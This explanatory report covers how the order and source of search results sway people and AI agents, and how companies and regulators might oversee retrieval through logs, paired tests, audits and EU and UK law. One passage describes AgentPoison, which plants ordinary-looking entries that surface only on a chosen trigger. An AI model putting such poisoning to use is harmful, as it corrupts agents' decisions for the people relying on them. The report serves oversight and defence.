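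| Results shown | First correct page | Right answers | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | Position 1 | 70% | 6% |
| Mostly correct | Position 3 | 59% | 13% |
| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly wrong | Position 1 | 23% | 35% |
| Mostly wrong | Position 3 | 23% | 41% |

A harmful answer is the opposite of the truth, such as saying that a useless treatment helps. Position had no statistically significant effect on either measure, though its effect on harmful answers came close (p = 0.06). The test was weak because the first correct page moved only two places and the experiment was small.

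In *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, Abualsaud and Smucker (2019) analysed which pages the students had opened. When most results were wrong, students whose first page was correct gave the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those whose first page was wrong. For the last page they opened, the figures were 41% and 18%. The last page was also the better predictor when most results were correct. This is the opposite of what we would expect if being read first gave a page special influence. But the last page may not have changed students' answers, because they chose when to stop, and some may have stopped once they found a page that agreed with what they already thought.

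In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), people made three searches in a row on debated topics. Some rankings led them to click more results and look further down the list, but here too the level of bias in the rankings didn't affect how their attitudes changed.

These results may be compatible with Epstein and Robertson's. Their participants had 30 pages on five screens, read mostly from the first screen and knew almost nothing else about the candidates, so a biased order meant they read mostly one side. Order should matter less when people can easily find both sides or already have a view. Ranking would then influence beliefs mainly by affecting what people read. No study described here varied the length of the list and people's prior knowledge together, so this explanation remains untested.

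A search engine may also answer a query directly above its results, for example with a short extract called a featured snippet. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) found that some users adopted whatever stance the snippet took on topics such as school uniforms, along with its reasoning. In *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, adding an answer box to a biased list cut the average number of results people opened from 4.3 to 3.4, but the rise in vote manipulation power (VMP) from 44.1% to 48.7% could have been due to chance.

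### Narrow search terms

The words people type also influence their search results. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) examined this in 21 studies with 9,906 participants. When people wrote a search term on one of six set topics, 9% to 34% of the terms leaned towards one answer, depending on the topic. The terms tended to lean towards what the person already believed, but the correlations were weak (0.13 to 0.24).

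The researchers assigned such terms at random to measure their effect. Some people searched Google for "nuclear energy is good" and others for "nuclear energy is bad", and then everyone gave their opinion. The two groups' average opinions differed by 1.39 standard deviations on nuclear energy, 1.08 on the health effects of caffeine and 0.29 on crime rates, with the other three topics in between. When people received identical results but believed they came from different search terms, their opinions didn't differ, so the content of the results caused the earlier differences.

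The effects were smaller when people chose the subject themselves. Participants named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and a custom search engine secretly returned results about either its benefits or its risks. On a seven-point scale, beliefs averaged 4.30 among those shown benefits and 3.62 among those shown risks. The paper gives the effect size as 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35.

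To measure an actual choice, Leung and Urminsky had 346 Dutch students search for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine, then offered them an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% chose the caffeinated version, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

ChatGPT produced similar differences, although its replies mentioned the opposing view. People who read answers from GPT-3.5, an early version, to opposite questions about gas prices, crime rates and nuclear energy ended up with beliefs about half a standard deviation apart.

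Asking people to correct for this themselves only partly helped. In a small study of 130 people, making a second search did not weaken the link between their earlier and later beliefs. In another study, before some people searched, researchers asked them to consider how the opposite search term might have changed their beliefs. This cut the gap between the benefits and risks groups from 1.67 points to 0.87.

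Leung and Urminsky tested a more direct remedy, which was to change the results themselves. They alternated results for a person's own search term with results for the broader term "caffeine health risks and benefits". Average belief moved from 4.22 to 4.72, towards a more positive view of caffeine, and people found the mixed results just as useful and relevant. The researchers didn't test whether the new beliefs were more accurate.

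People largely kept their prior beliefs even when they saw broad results. In a study of 751 people, each extra point of belief in caffeine's benefits before the search predicted 0.64 extra points afterwards when people used their own search terms, and 0.55 when everyone searched for both benefits and risks. An experiment that assigns opposite search terms is therefore better evidence of how much results can change beliefs than of how much people's usual searches do.

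### What audits of real search engines can show

All these experiments controlled what people saw. An audit instead records what a real search engine returns, usually with software that sends queries and saves the results. It can show that an engine favours certain sources or viewpoints, which an experiment with a mock engine can't, but it can't measure changes in belief because it involves no readers.

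Urman, Makhortykh and Ulloa (2021), in *The Matter of Chance*, audited six search engines on 26 February 2020, during the American presidential primaries. They ran 200 automated browsers, about 32 or 33 per engine, from identical machines in Frankfurt. The browsers searched simultaneously for "us elections", "donald trump", "joe biden" and "bernie sanders", and deleted their history after each search so that it couldn't affect later results.

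The results differed substantially between engines, and some engines favoured different types of source for different candidates. Even identical browsers using the same engine got different results. What a voter sees therefore depends partly on chance, and auditors who send each query only once could mistake a random difference for bias. The same problem arises when an agent's answers vary between runs.

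The study's evidence comes from four queries sent on one day from outside the United States. It can't show which results voters opened or whether any voters changed their minds. Urman and colleagues rely on Epstein and Robertson's experiments for the claim that such differences can shift votes, and cite the 20% and 80% figures without mentioning Zweig's objections.

An audit by Kulshrestha and colleagues found that during the 2016 primaries, Google's results for "Donald Trump" had a slight conservative bias and its results for "Hillary Clinton" had a slight liberal bias. Epstein and colleagues' 2017 experiment used much more biased lists, which ranked 15 pages strongly favouring one candidate above 15 that favoured the opponent. To estimate the effect of a real ranking, researchers would need to test several strengths of bias, including ones as mild as those found in audits.

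Research on health searches comes closest to providing both kinds of evidence. White and Hassan audited a major search engine and found that, on average, 81% of the top ten results for a medical treatment reported that it helps, 12% were inconclusive and 7% reported that it doesn't help. Pogacar and colleagues chose their mix of eight results to two because it resembled these proportions. The match is good for treatments that don't work, since most of the results are then wrong. But most are right when the treatment does work, so the audit doesn't imply that searching usually makes people's medical decisions worse.

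## How the order of results changes what agents choose

People mostly read the results near the top of a list, and an agent with only a few tool calls has to do much the same. Agents often choose differently when only the order of their options changes. The effect tends to be strongest when the agent has read little, or when nothing it has read settles the choice. It shrinks or disappears when the agent recognises a clear reason to prefer one option.

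### One page of results in two orders

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested ten models in 200 small invented worlds. Each world has a question no model could answer from memory. In one world, the question is who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. That world contains 20 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. Three name the right person, Ines Ashdown, two wrongly name Maren Morrow, and 15 are irrelevant.

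The agent had a keyword search tool that showed short excerpts from three documents, and a second tool that opened a document in full. It could make only three calls, enough to search once and open two documents. The first search always returned one document naming Morrow, one naming Ashdown and one irrelevant document. The agent answered each question twice, once with the wrong document ahead of the right one and once with the two swapped.

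Putting the wrong document first raised the share of wrong answers in nine of the ten models, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The last two columns cover only the runs with the wrong document first:

| Model | Rise in wrong answers (points) | Runs with no choice | Wrong after opening the right document | Wrong without opening it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 89% | 4% of 192 | 100% of 8 |
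| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 14% | 34% of 165 | 51% of 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 67% | 16% of 190 | 100% of 10 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 64% | 12% of 175 | 100% of 24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 3% | 0% of 58 | 43% of 142 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | 41% | 41% of 198 | 100% of 2 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 53% | 22% of 159 | 100% of 41 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 8% | 69% of 193 | 29% of 7 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 21% | 66% of 181 | 100% of 19 |

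The tenth model, Claude Fable 5, returned nothing in 74 of its 400 runs. Its effect could be anywhere from −8.5 to +28.5 points, depending on what the missing answers would have been.

Many agents declined to choose because the documents disagreed, which makes some effects of order look small. GLM-5 declined in 91% of runs with the wrong document first and 86% of runs with the right document first. When it did choose, it nearly always followed the first document, so nearly all of its answers were wrong when the wrong document came first, and almost none were when the right one did.

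### Unopened documents and ignored ones

Opus 5 opened the right document in 58 of 200 runs and never gave a wrong answer in those, but it answered wrongly in 43% of the other 142. GPT-5.6 Sol opened the right document in 193 of 200 runs and still gave the wrong answer in 69% of those.

More tool calls might help an agent like Opus 5 but would probably help one like Sol little. The evidence is only suggestive, because the agents chose which documents to open, so the runs in which they opened the right one may differ in other ways. The excerpts in the list also often revealed the answer, so an agent that never opened the Ashdown document could still have read "directed by Ines ..." there.

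Making agents open more documents doesn't always help. In a related experiment, the user suggested a wrong answer, and Xiao and Yu told some agents to open at least one source for each candidate. The instruction raised Sol's accuracy by 21 points but lowered MiniMax's by 12.5.

### What changes when the agent gets everything

Xiao and Yu also gave the models the full text of all five documents that named a candidate, without a search tool. Changing which document came first then had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models. Only Qwen3-Next gave more wrong answers when a wrong document came first, an increase of 7.5 points.

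The two conditions differ in several ways, so this doesn't prove that searching causes the order effect. The models with all the documents read full texts instead of excerpts and had no calls to ration. The researchers also reshuffled the other four documents between runs. Perhaps most importantly, these models could see that three documents named Ashdown and only two named Morrow. An agent that had opened one document of each kind had a tie, with almost nothing in the wording to break it. When asked to tell the two kinds apart, Haiku 4.5 was right only 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Order may have mattered during search mainly because it broke ties.

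Real documents are longer and usually offer more clues, such as a date or an author, and the agents on BrowseComp-Plus could make 20 or more searches. Both differences could make order matter less. The size of the effect also depends on the rules of the test. Under two earlier sets of rules, every model again favored the first document, but the effect for Opus 5 was 7 points with one set and 36 with the other. Scoring errors matter less, since removing the ones the researchers found lowered the main result for Opus 5 from 26 points to 23.

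Other experiments have found order effects even when the model has all the passages in its prompt. *Stable-RAG* (2026) tested the same five documents in all 120 possible orders, and the model's final answers varied with the order. *ReFilter* (2026) reports that shuffling the retrieved passages lowered the accuracy of standard systems. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave models one document on each side of a yes-or-no question. Llama 3.1 70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document that supported that answer came first. Giving the model all the passages in full therefore seems to reduce the effect of order without reliably removing it.

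### Choosing a product from a ranked list

The order of results also affects shopping agents, even when they don't have to open anything. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) asked three models to buy one of eight products, such as a stapler or an office lamp. They shuffled the products' positions and randomly varied the prices, ratings, review counts and badges. The agent saw a web page with pictures in one version and only a ranked text list, similar to a search tool's output, in another.

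To separate position from everything else, the researchers fitted a standard model of choice:

chance of choosing product j = exp(U(j)) / sum over all eight products k of exp(U(k))

U(j) is the product's appeal, which adds up separate contributions from its position, price, rating and other features. For Claude Sonnet 4, first place in the text list added 2.01 to the appeal compared with last place, which multiplies the odds by e^2.01, or about 7.5. The fitted values give these chances for eight products that differ only in position:

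| Position | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 16% |
| 2 | 16% | 11% | 14% |
| 3 | 16% | 13% | 22% |
| 4 | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 13% | 10% |
| 6 | 8% | 11% | 9% |
| 7 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 8 | 4% | 9% | 11% |

If position had no effect, every cell would be 12.5%. Gemini chose the third position most often, so the best place in the list depends on the model. It can also depend on the model's version. On the web page, Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the bottom row before an update and the top row after it.

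Telling the models to ignore position had a limited effect. The advantage of first place over last fell from 2.01 to 1.95 for Claude and from 1.08 to 0.74 for GPT-4.1. Adding that the customer was price-sensitive reduced the advantage to 1.15 for Claude and almost to zero for GPT-4.1. The original prompt included no requirements, so the agents had little basis for choosing. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones may behave differently.

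Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured the monetary value of a product's position. They offered models two closely matched products and added a sales claim, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one. GPT-4o chose the first option in 56.3% of 14,976 trials, where chance would give 50%. The share rose to about 65% when the claims had little effect.

The 56.3% average understates the bias in close decisions, because in most trials one product cost up to 26% more, and that difference often determined the choice. In trials without a sales claim, the models almost always chose the first product when prices were equal. The researchers then raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. For models that responded strongly to price, this took an increase of at most 3.2%, or about $4 on a $130 pair of headphones. It took 14% for GPT-4o mini and more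 than 80% for Nova Micro and Llama 3.1 8B, which largely ignored price.

A bias can therefore decide nearly every tie and still be outweighed by a small difference in price. The large effect on Claude Sonnet 4 is consistent with this, because the products in that experiment also differed in brand, rating and reviews, which makes the best one harder to identify. Buecheler and colleagues used only six pairs of products in each of two categories, so their exact figures may not apply to other goods.

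Small position effects could grow if a list ranks options by how often earlier agents chose them. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a song-choice experiment in which AI agents showed less position bias than people did, but warns that even a small bias could make a group of agents converge on whatever happened to be at the top early on.

### Choosing a tool

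Agents also choose among tools, such as email senders or weather services, by reading lists of descriptions. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, gave two small models, GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.4 mini, pairs of tools with identical descriptions. Both models chose the tool listed first in about 86% of trials and the second in 14%.

In a smaller exploratory test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first of two equivalent tools only 21% of the time. Yet the same model followed the first document in Xiao and Yu's experiment. The position a model favours in one task may not predict which it will favour in another.

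The order of results made no difference to GPT-5.4 nano's choice when one tool clearly couldn't do the job because it didn't cover the necessary region or language. Order did matter when the limit was a number in a sentence of the tool's description. In one task, the agent had to email 120 people. One tool allowed only three recipients and the other allowed 500, but the weaker tool's description also included praise such as "world-class". Across four tasks of this kind, nano chose the capable tool in 49% of trials: about 84% when it came second and about 14% when it came first.

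A model can therefore fail to use a decisive fact even when it is in the text. When Wang removed the praise and put the limits in separate labelled fields, nano chose the capable tool in 88% of trials, and the gap between positions fell from 71 to 20 points. Mini made far fewer of these mistakes, so stronger models may have less trouble with such limits.

### Repeated evidence and favoured sources

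The order of results also matters because similar passages often rank close together. Copies of a text contain the same words and have nearly the same embeddings, so both keyword and vector search can fill the top results with versions of one claim.

Naphade tested how models respond to such repetition by giving them up to ten documents that all opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question. The documents either came from different web pages or were paraphrases of a single document. DeepSeek-R1-8B changed its answer on 67.6% of questions with distinct documents and 76.5% with paraphrases. Three other models also changed their answers more often with paraphrases, by 6 to 12 percentage points.

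Ten versions of one document contain no more evidence than the original, so a careful reader would give them less weight than ten independent sources. Part of the effect of repetition may come from clearer writing, since a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the distinct documents were paragraphs from the web, many of them weak. With only one or two documents, distinct evidence changed Llama 3.1 70B's answers more often than repetition did. Repetition also had less influence on that model when it had already read both sides.

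Agents also respond to the source of a passage. In *Source Preference in the Wild*, Song, Park and colleagues (2026) had 12 models search the web for products, hotels and research papers. To remove the effect of position, they rotated each list until every result had appeared once in every place. They compared results that met the same requirements. For example, ten models favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia.

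These preferences could outweigh how well an item met the requirements. The researchers compared pairs in which one item met one requirement fewer than the other, and counted the cases in which an agent chose only one of the two. When the worse item came from a source the model favoured and the better one from a source it avoided, agents typically chose the worse item 68% of the time. The figure was 2% when the sources were swapped and 19% when both were neutral.

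The source's name alone affected which products the models chose. With the title and content fixed, GPT-5.6 Luna chose a product 27 points more often when it was labelled with a source the model favoured than with one the model avoided. The difference was positive for all 12 models in all three fields, though it was sometimes too small to rule out chance.

Relying on the source can be reasonable, since a shop's name can indicate its prices or reliability. The agents seem to have used it partly to make up for missing information. When Song and colleagues added the same suitable price to both products, the five models they tested chose the favoured source 3 to 28 points less often. Training can also create such a preference. Three small models learned to favour an invented shop after it had offered the better product in 80% of their training examples, much as some retrievers learned to favour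 machine-written text.

### Same passages, different decisions

Two retrievers can therefore lead an agent to different decisions even if they return the same passages. In the heater case with k = 4, both return the same four passages, but keyword search ranks the 30-day refund rule first, while vector search ranks the defects rule first. An agent that reads them in full will probably see that the defects rule applies and pay the refund either way. An agent that sees only excerpts and opens the top result may stop there, because either rule seems to settle the matter. It would then refuse the refund with keyword search and pay it with vector search.

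The order of results may influence an agent's choice even when it opens both conflicting rules. GPT-5.6 Sol usually opened both and still tended to follow the document at the top.

If keyword search usually puts the general rule first and vector search usually puts the exception first, an agent that tends to follow the first rule it reads will pay more refunds after a switch to vector search. Comparing the retrievers' recall would not reveal this change, because both found every relevant passage.

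## Whether retrieval needs its own oversight

A company that tests its agent only when the model changes can miss a change in the agent's decisions caused by the search tool. The evidence supports running tests before replacing a retriever and keeping a record of what the agent read. The case for public rules on how a company's internal search must rank passages is weaker. As of December 2026, the main European and British laws on ranking impose no such rules and mostly cover public search engines and marketplaces.

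### What there is to oversee

Oversight has to cover the retriever's settings as well as its version, since retuning BM25 can matter as much as replacing it. It also has to cover the collection, because new documents can push old ones out of the top results.

An agent's search choices affect what it reads. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes systems in which the model decides whether to search, what query to send, which source to use and when to stop. Two runs with the same retriever can therefore retrieve different evidence, and nobody can tell why without seeing the queries.

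*Before Reasoning Can Fail* (2026) studies agents that search and then answer without opening any of the results. It proposes READ-GATE, a rule in the software around the agent that can reject an answer until the agent has opened a result. The rule wouldn't have helped GPT-5.6 Sol, which usually opened the right document but still tended to follow the one ranked first. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the search returned, what the agent opened and what it cited.

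The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) sets a wider boundary for oversight, from who may add documents to the collection to what the agent may do with the results. One attack it describes, AgentPoison, plants ordinary-looking entries that the search returns only when a chosen trigger appears.

### Reasons to check retrieval separately

A retriever can change while the agent's language model stays the same. A supplier might update an embedding model, or an engineer might set the retriever to return fewer results to save money. This is a good reason to test whenever retrieval changes, but the test could still cover the whole agent rather than retrieval alone.

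Irankhah and Arif argue against relying on averages, because averages hide the queries that a new retriever breaks. Few of those failures stopped their test model from answering correctly, so a list of the broken queries shows where to look for harm but not how much there is.

The third argument is that someone who reads the answer can't see what the search left out. A customer whose refund the agent refuses can check that the 30-day rule exists, but can't tell that the search left out an exception for defects, which ranked third. Citations don't help, because they list only what the agent used. Without a stored record, investigators can only guess afterwards which passage led to an action, according to *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory. This is the strongest reason for keeping separate records, since a later test can't recover an evidence packet once the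 collection has changed.

*ContextNest* (2026) argues that retrieval needs its own layer of governance software to track who wrote each document, which version the agent used and whether anyone altered it after indexing. The paper accepts that companies can already add these features to their systems, and claims only that retrieval doesn't provide them by itself. This argument supports keeping the records, but doesn't show that a company needs a separate product or team to keep them.

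### Reasons not to

One objection to overseeing retrieval separately is that testing the whole agent already covers it. *SoK* (2026), a review of agentic retrieval, offers some support by treating these agents as systems that make a sequence of decisions rather than as extended search pipelines. But it doesn't argue against separate oversight, and it recommends keeping planning, retrieval and memory in separate modules.

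Testing only the final decisions can miss right decisions made for the wrong reason. In an experiment in *Correct Is Not Governed* (2026), the agent could choose the expected action while citing a document that had no authority over the case, even though the search had found all the policy text that applied. A shop's agent might likewise refuse a 40-day return of a working heater by citing last year's refund rule instead of the current one. The refusal would be right while both rules had a 30-day limit, but wrong if the shop extended the limit to 60 days and the agent kept citing the old rule.

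A test of retrieval alone would have missed that error too, because the search had worked. The paper's system did better, but it also used an extra model call to judge which documents applied, and the experiment can't separate that call's effect from that of the rest of the design. In practice, evaluations should score the decision and the evidence together.

Another objection is that the harness and run-to-run variation can matter as much as the retriever. The experiments support this, which is a reason to record the harness version and repeat each run. But the retriever also made a clear difference on hard research questions when the model and harness stayed the same, so it shouldn't be ignored.

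Logs also cost money, but reviewing them would cost far more than storing them. A packet of 16,000 characters, the limit in Pavlíček and colleagues' fact-checker, takes up about 16 kilobytes. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day would fill about 6 gigabytes a year if it built one packet of that size per decision, or 120 gigabytes if it built 20.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because a query can contain a customer's address or illness. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recommends removing personal information when indexing documents and enforcing access rights during each search. Neither step removes personal details from queries, so a company also has to limit who can read the query logs and how long it keeps them.

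Google makes the last objection, that published ranking rules invite gaming, most clearly. In February 2026, it responded to ranking rules proposed by the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In its *Response to CMA Consultation on Proposed Search Conduct Requirements*, Google warned that the disclosure and complaint-handling duties could expose its search engine to "exploitation and manipulation by spammers and bad actors".

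Publishing a retriever's details creates a real risk, because anyone who knows that it favours short passages with repeated names can write such passages, as the researchers who built the foil documents did. But a company can instead keep a private log or let an auditor inspect its retriever in confidence. Google describes such an inspection in its response, noting that the CMA spent 12 months collecting data, documents and explanations from Google's engineers. Google argues that this allowed the regulator to verify the company's approach to ranking.

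### Testing before a change

A paired test runs the old and new retrievers on the same stored queries, then runs the agent with each retriever and compares the decisions. Irankhah and Arif's software can do the first step with a company's own search records. They caution that the result is "not itself a deployment decision rule", and someone still has to decide which losses matter. A shop should worry more if the new retriever loses the notice that a heater can overheat than if it loses the advice on curtains.

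The test can also show whether decisions have shifted in one direction. Irankhah and Arif's formula for the uncertainty in a retriever's net gain works for decisions too. Let a be the number of refund claims that changed from refusal to payment, b the number that changed the other way and n the total number of claims. The net shift, with its 95% interval, is:

(a − b) ± 1.96 × √[ a + b − (a − b)² / n ]

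Suppose 70 of 1,000 decisions change after a switch of retrieval method. If 45 change to payment and 25 to refusal, the net shift is 20, with an interval from about 4 to 36, so chance probably doesn't explain it. If the split is 38 to 32, the net shift is 6 and the interval runs from −10 to 22, which is compatible with no shift. Run-to-run variation raises the count of 70, but on average it adds nothing to the net shift, because it is as likely to move a decision one way as the other.

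A paired test can catch broken queries and one-sided shifts before they affect customers. It misses problems with questions that nobody included. It also misses an attack like AgentPoison unless a test query contains the trigger, and it goes out of date as the collection grows. Replaying stored queries doesn't show what an agent would do with the new results, because its second query depends on what its first search returned. Testing that requires running the agent itself.

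### Recording what the agent read

A stored record lets someone investigate a decision after the fact. Here is what one could look like for the heater claim, with BM25 and only the top passage going to the model:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | Claim 1187, 3 December 2026, 10:42: refund refused |
| Model and harness | Support model 5.1, harness 2.3 |
| Retriever | BM25, k1 = 1.2, b = 0.75, k = 1 |
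| Collection | Shop policies as of 1 December, 200 passages |
| Query | "refund for faulty heater returned after 40 days" |
| Ranked list and scores | Refund rule 10.1; heater guide 4.9; defects rule 4.4; recall notice 4.4 |
| Given to the model | Refund rule, version 7, full text |
| Cited | Refund rule, version 7 |
| Further searches | None |

The entry has no field for opened documents because this harness puts the passage straight into the prompt. It uses a claim number instead of the customer's name.

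A reviewer can see that the defects rule tied for third place and that the model never received it. Rerunning the claim with k = 4 would show whether the missing rule changes the decision. A reviewer who had only the cited passage would have found nothing wrong, so the log has to include results below the cutoff.

This log still omits passages that the retriever ranked far from the top, so the reviewer would need a second search method to find them. It also doesn't prove that the refund rule caused the refusal. To test that, someone has to remove the passage containing the rule and run the agent several more times.

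For longer tasks, *LEDGER* (2026) arranges the captured records into a graph that links each claim in an agent's output to the actions, files and checks behind it. A person then follows the links and judges whether the evidence is good enough.

Such tools are still incomplete. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of evidence tracing, found that systems often record sources or tool calls but only partly connect them to individual claims. None of the benchmarks it lists tests the whole chain from source to action, and the descriptions it reviewed don't show that anyone could detect tampering with the logs. That matters in a refund dispute, because the shop holds the only copy of the logs.

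### Outside audits

An outside auditor can look for problems that a company has missed or would rather not find, such as a retriever that favours the company's own products. Auditors can test a public search engine from outside, but to test an internal retriever they need access to its software, document collection and logs.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered requiring an independent audit of Google's ranking, then decided not to. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) records that publishers and other companies, including the Guardian Media Group, Skyscanner and Trainline, supported a baseline audit by a third party. Google called the audit unnecessary and inefficient, and offered to audit itself under the CMA's supervision.

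The CMA chose a lighter approach "in the first instance", to avoid imposing undue costs. Google must submit an implementation plan, describe its internal policies and how it enforces them, and report on its compliance every six months in the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. The regulator can still demand information, commission a report from outside experts or open an investigation, but it starts from Google's own account. An independent audit would have been more likely to find a problem that Google had overlooked.

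Audits have limits too. An annual audit can miss a retriever that a company used for two months and then replaced, unless the company kept the logs. The auditor also depends on the company for access, and may see only the parts that the company thinks are relevant.

### What the law requires in December 2026

| Law | Status on 5 December 2026 | Duty that concerns retrieval | Does it cover a company's internal retriever? |
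|---|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2019/1150 | In force, with repeal proposed | Marketplaces and search engines describe their main ranking factors | Not for a company's own documents; probably if it ranks other sellers' offers for consumers |
| EU Digital Services Act | In force; ChatGPT's added duties start in January 2027 | The largest services assess risks, undergo audits and give researchers data | Only as part of a very large public service |
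| EU AI Act, logging | Starts on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | High-risk systems record events automatically | Yes, within a high-risk system |
| UK fair ranking rules | Google must comply by 17 December 2026 | Google ranks results fairly and announces major changes | No, except for AI features in Google Search |

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1150* (2019) protects businesses that depend on marketplaces and search engines to reach consumers. Under Article 5, a marketplace must state in its terms and conditions the main factors that determine its rankings and the reasons for their relative importance. A search engine must publish a description of its main ranking factors in plain language. Better Regulation's *Article 5 Ranking* shows that Article 5 also remains in force in British law.

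Search Engine Land's *New EU regulations compel more transparency for search rankings* quotes an exemption from this disclosure for algorithms and for information that would let people deceive consumers by manipulating results. A marketplace could therefore name page speed as a factor without publishing its formula.

A shop's search over its own refund policies falls outside these rules because it doesn't connect other businesses with consumers. A marketplace agent that ranks other sellers' heaters would probably be covered, since the regulation applies regardless of the technology the marketplace uses and mentions voice assistants.

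The European Commission's Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify digital law, would repeal the P2B Regulation. As of 7 October 2026, the legislative tracker BILL listed the proposal as under negotiation between the EU institutions. Some provisions would remain for a time because other laws refer to them. Göhsl (2026) notes in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms, relies on the regulation to define a search engine.

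The Digital Services Act has stricter rules for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 27 requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, and Article 38 requires the largest services to offer at least one option that doesn't rely on profiling the user. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT, whose search feature had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large online search engine. It was the first chatbot to receive that status.

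From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, submit to independent audits and give researchers access to data. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the risk assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, including the effect on news publishers. It is less clear how far the duties extend to conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" that OpenAI also has to assess.

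Of the four laws, this one comes closest to an outside audit with data access. Approved researchers can request data on risks such as harm to elections or media pluralism, and the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is already using this right to study Google's AI Overviews, the written answers above Google's search results. The law targets risks on that scale, so it would do little for one customer whose agent missed a refund rule. These duties don't cover a company's private help desk.

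The AI Act is the only one of the four that could require an ordinary company to log what its agent does. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and users of those systems to keep the logs for at least six months. High-risk uses include judging a person's creditworthiness and screening job applicants, but not deciding heater refunds.

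The Act doesn't specifically require a record of each evidence packet. For most systems, the log has to help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. These include the database searched and the input that led to a match. A bank could reasonably conclude that its credit agent needs a similar record of retrieved passages, but it could also read the article as allowing a less detailed log.

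None of these logging duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank that switches its credit agent from BM25 to dense retrieval in 2028 would have to work out whether that counts as a significant change.

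The same regulation lets the EU's AI Office appoint independent auditors and order the companies it directly supervises to explain their systems and retain data. The Office could apply these powers to a retriever inside such a system, but it decides when to use them.

Britain's fair ranking rules apply only to Google. The CMA's *Notice under Section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to rank unpaid results by objective criteria and to treat its own services like those of competitors. Google must give 30 business days' notice of changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA.

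Some of these changes resemble a switch from keyword to vector search. The CMA says that Google would probably have had to give 15 days' notice before introducing BERT, a language model it began using in 2019 to interpret queries. Google would also have had to explain the purpose of the change, but the CMA's *Interpretative Notes in relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* let it withhold the signals behind its scores and anything that could help people manipulate the results.

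The rules cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, and the CMA expects them to apply as Google adds agents to Search. OpenAttribution, which responded to the consultation, says they don't cover Gemini, Google's separate chatbot, so the rules could apply to the answer to a question in one Google product but not in another. OpenAttribution wanted the CMA to define the scope by what a feature does, so that Google couldn't escape the rules by moving a feature to another product.

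### Security guidance

Security guidance covers internal retrievers that these ranking laws leave out, but it is voluntary. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, included vector and embedding weaknesses in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. It recommends access controls on stored embeddings, checks on where documents come from, and detailed retrieval logs that nobody can alter.

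*Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) gives similar advice from an engineering point of view. It treats the retriever as a "living service" that needs continuous maintenance, and recommends tracking recall, cost, how current the results are and whether answers are based on the retrieved text. These measures would help a team notice that its search was getting worse, but the team could still miss that a new retriever had made refunds harder to get.
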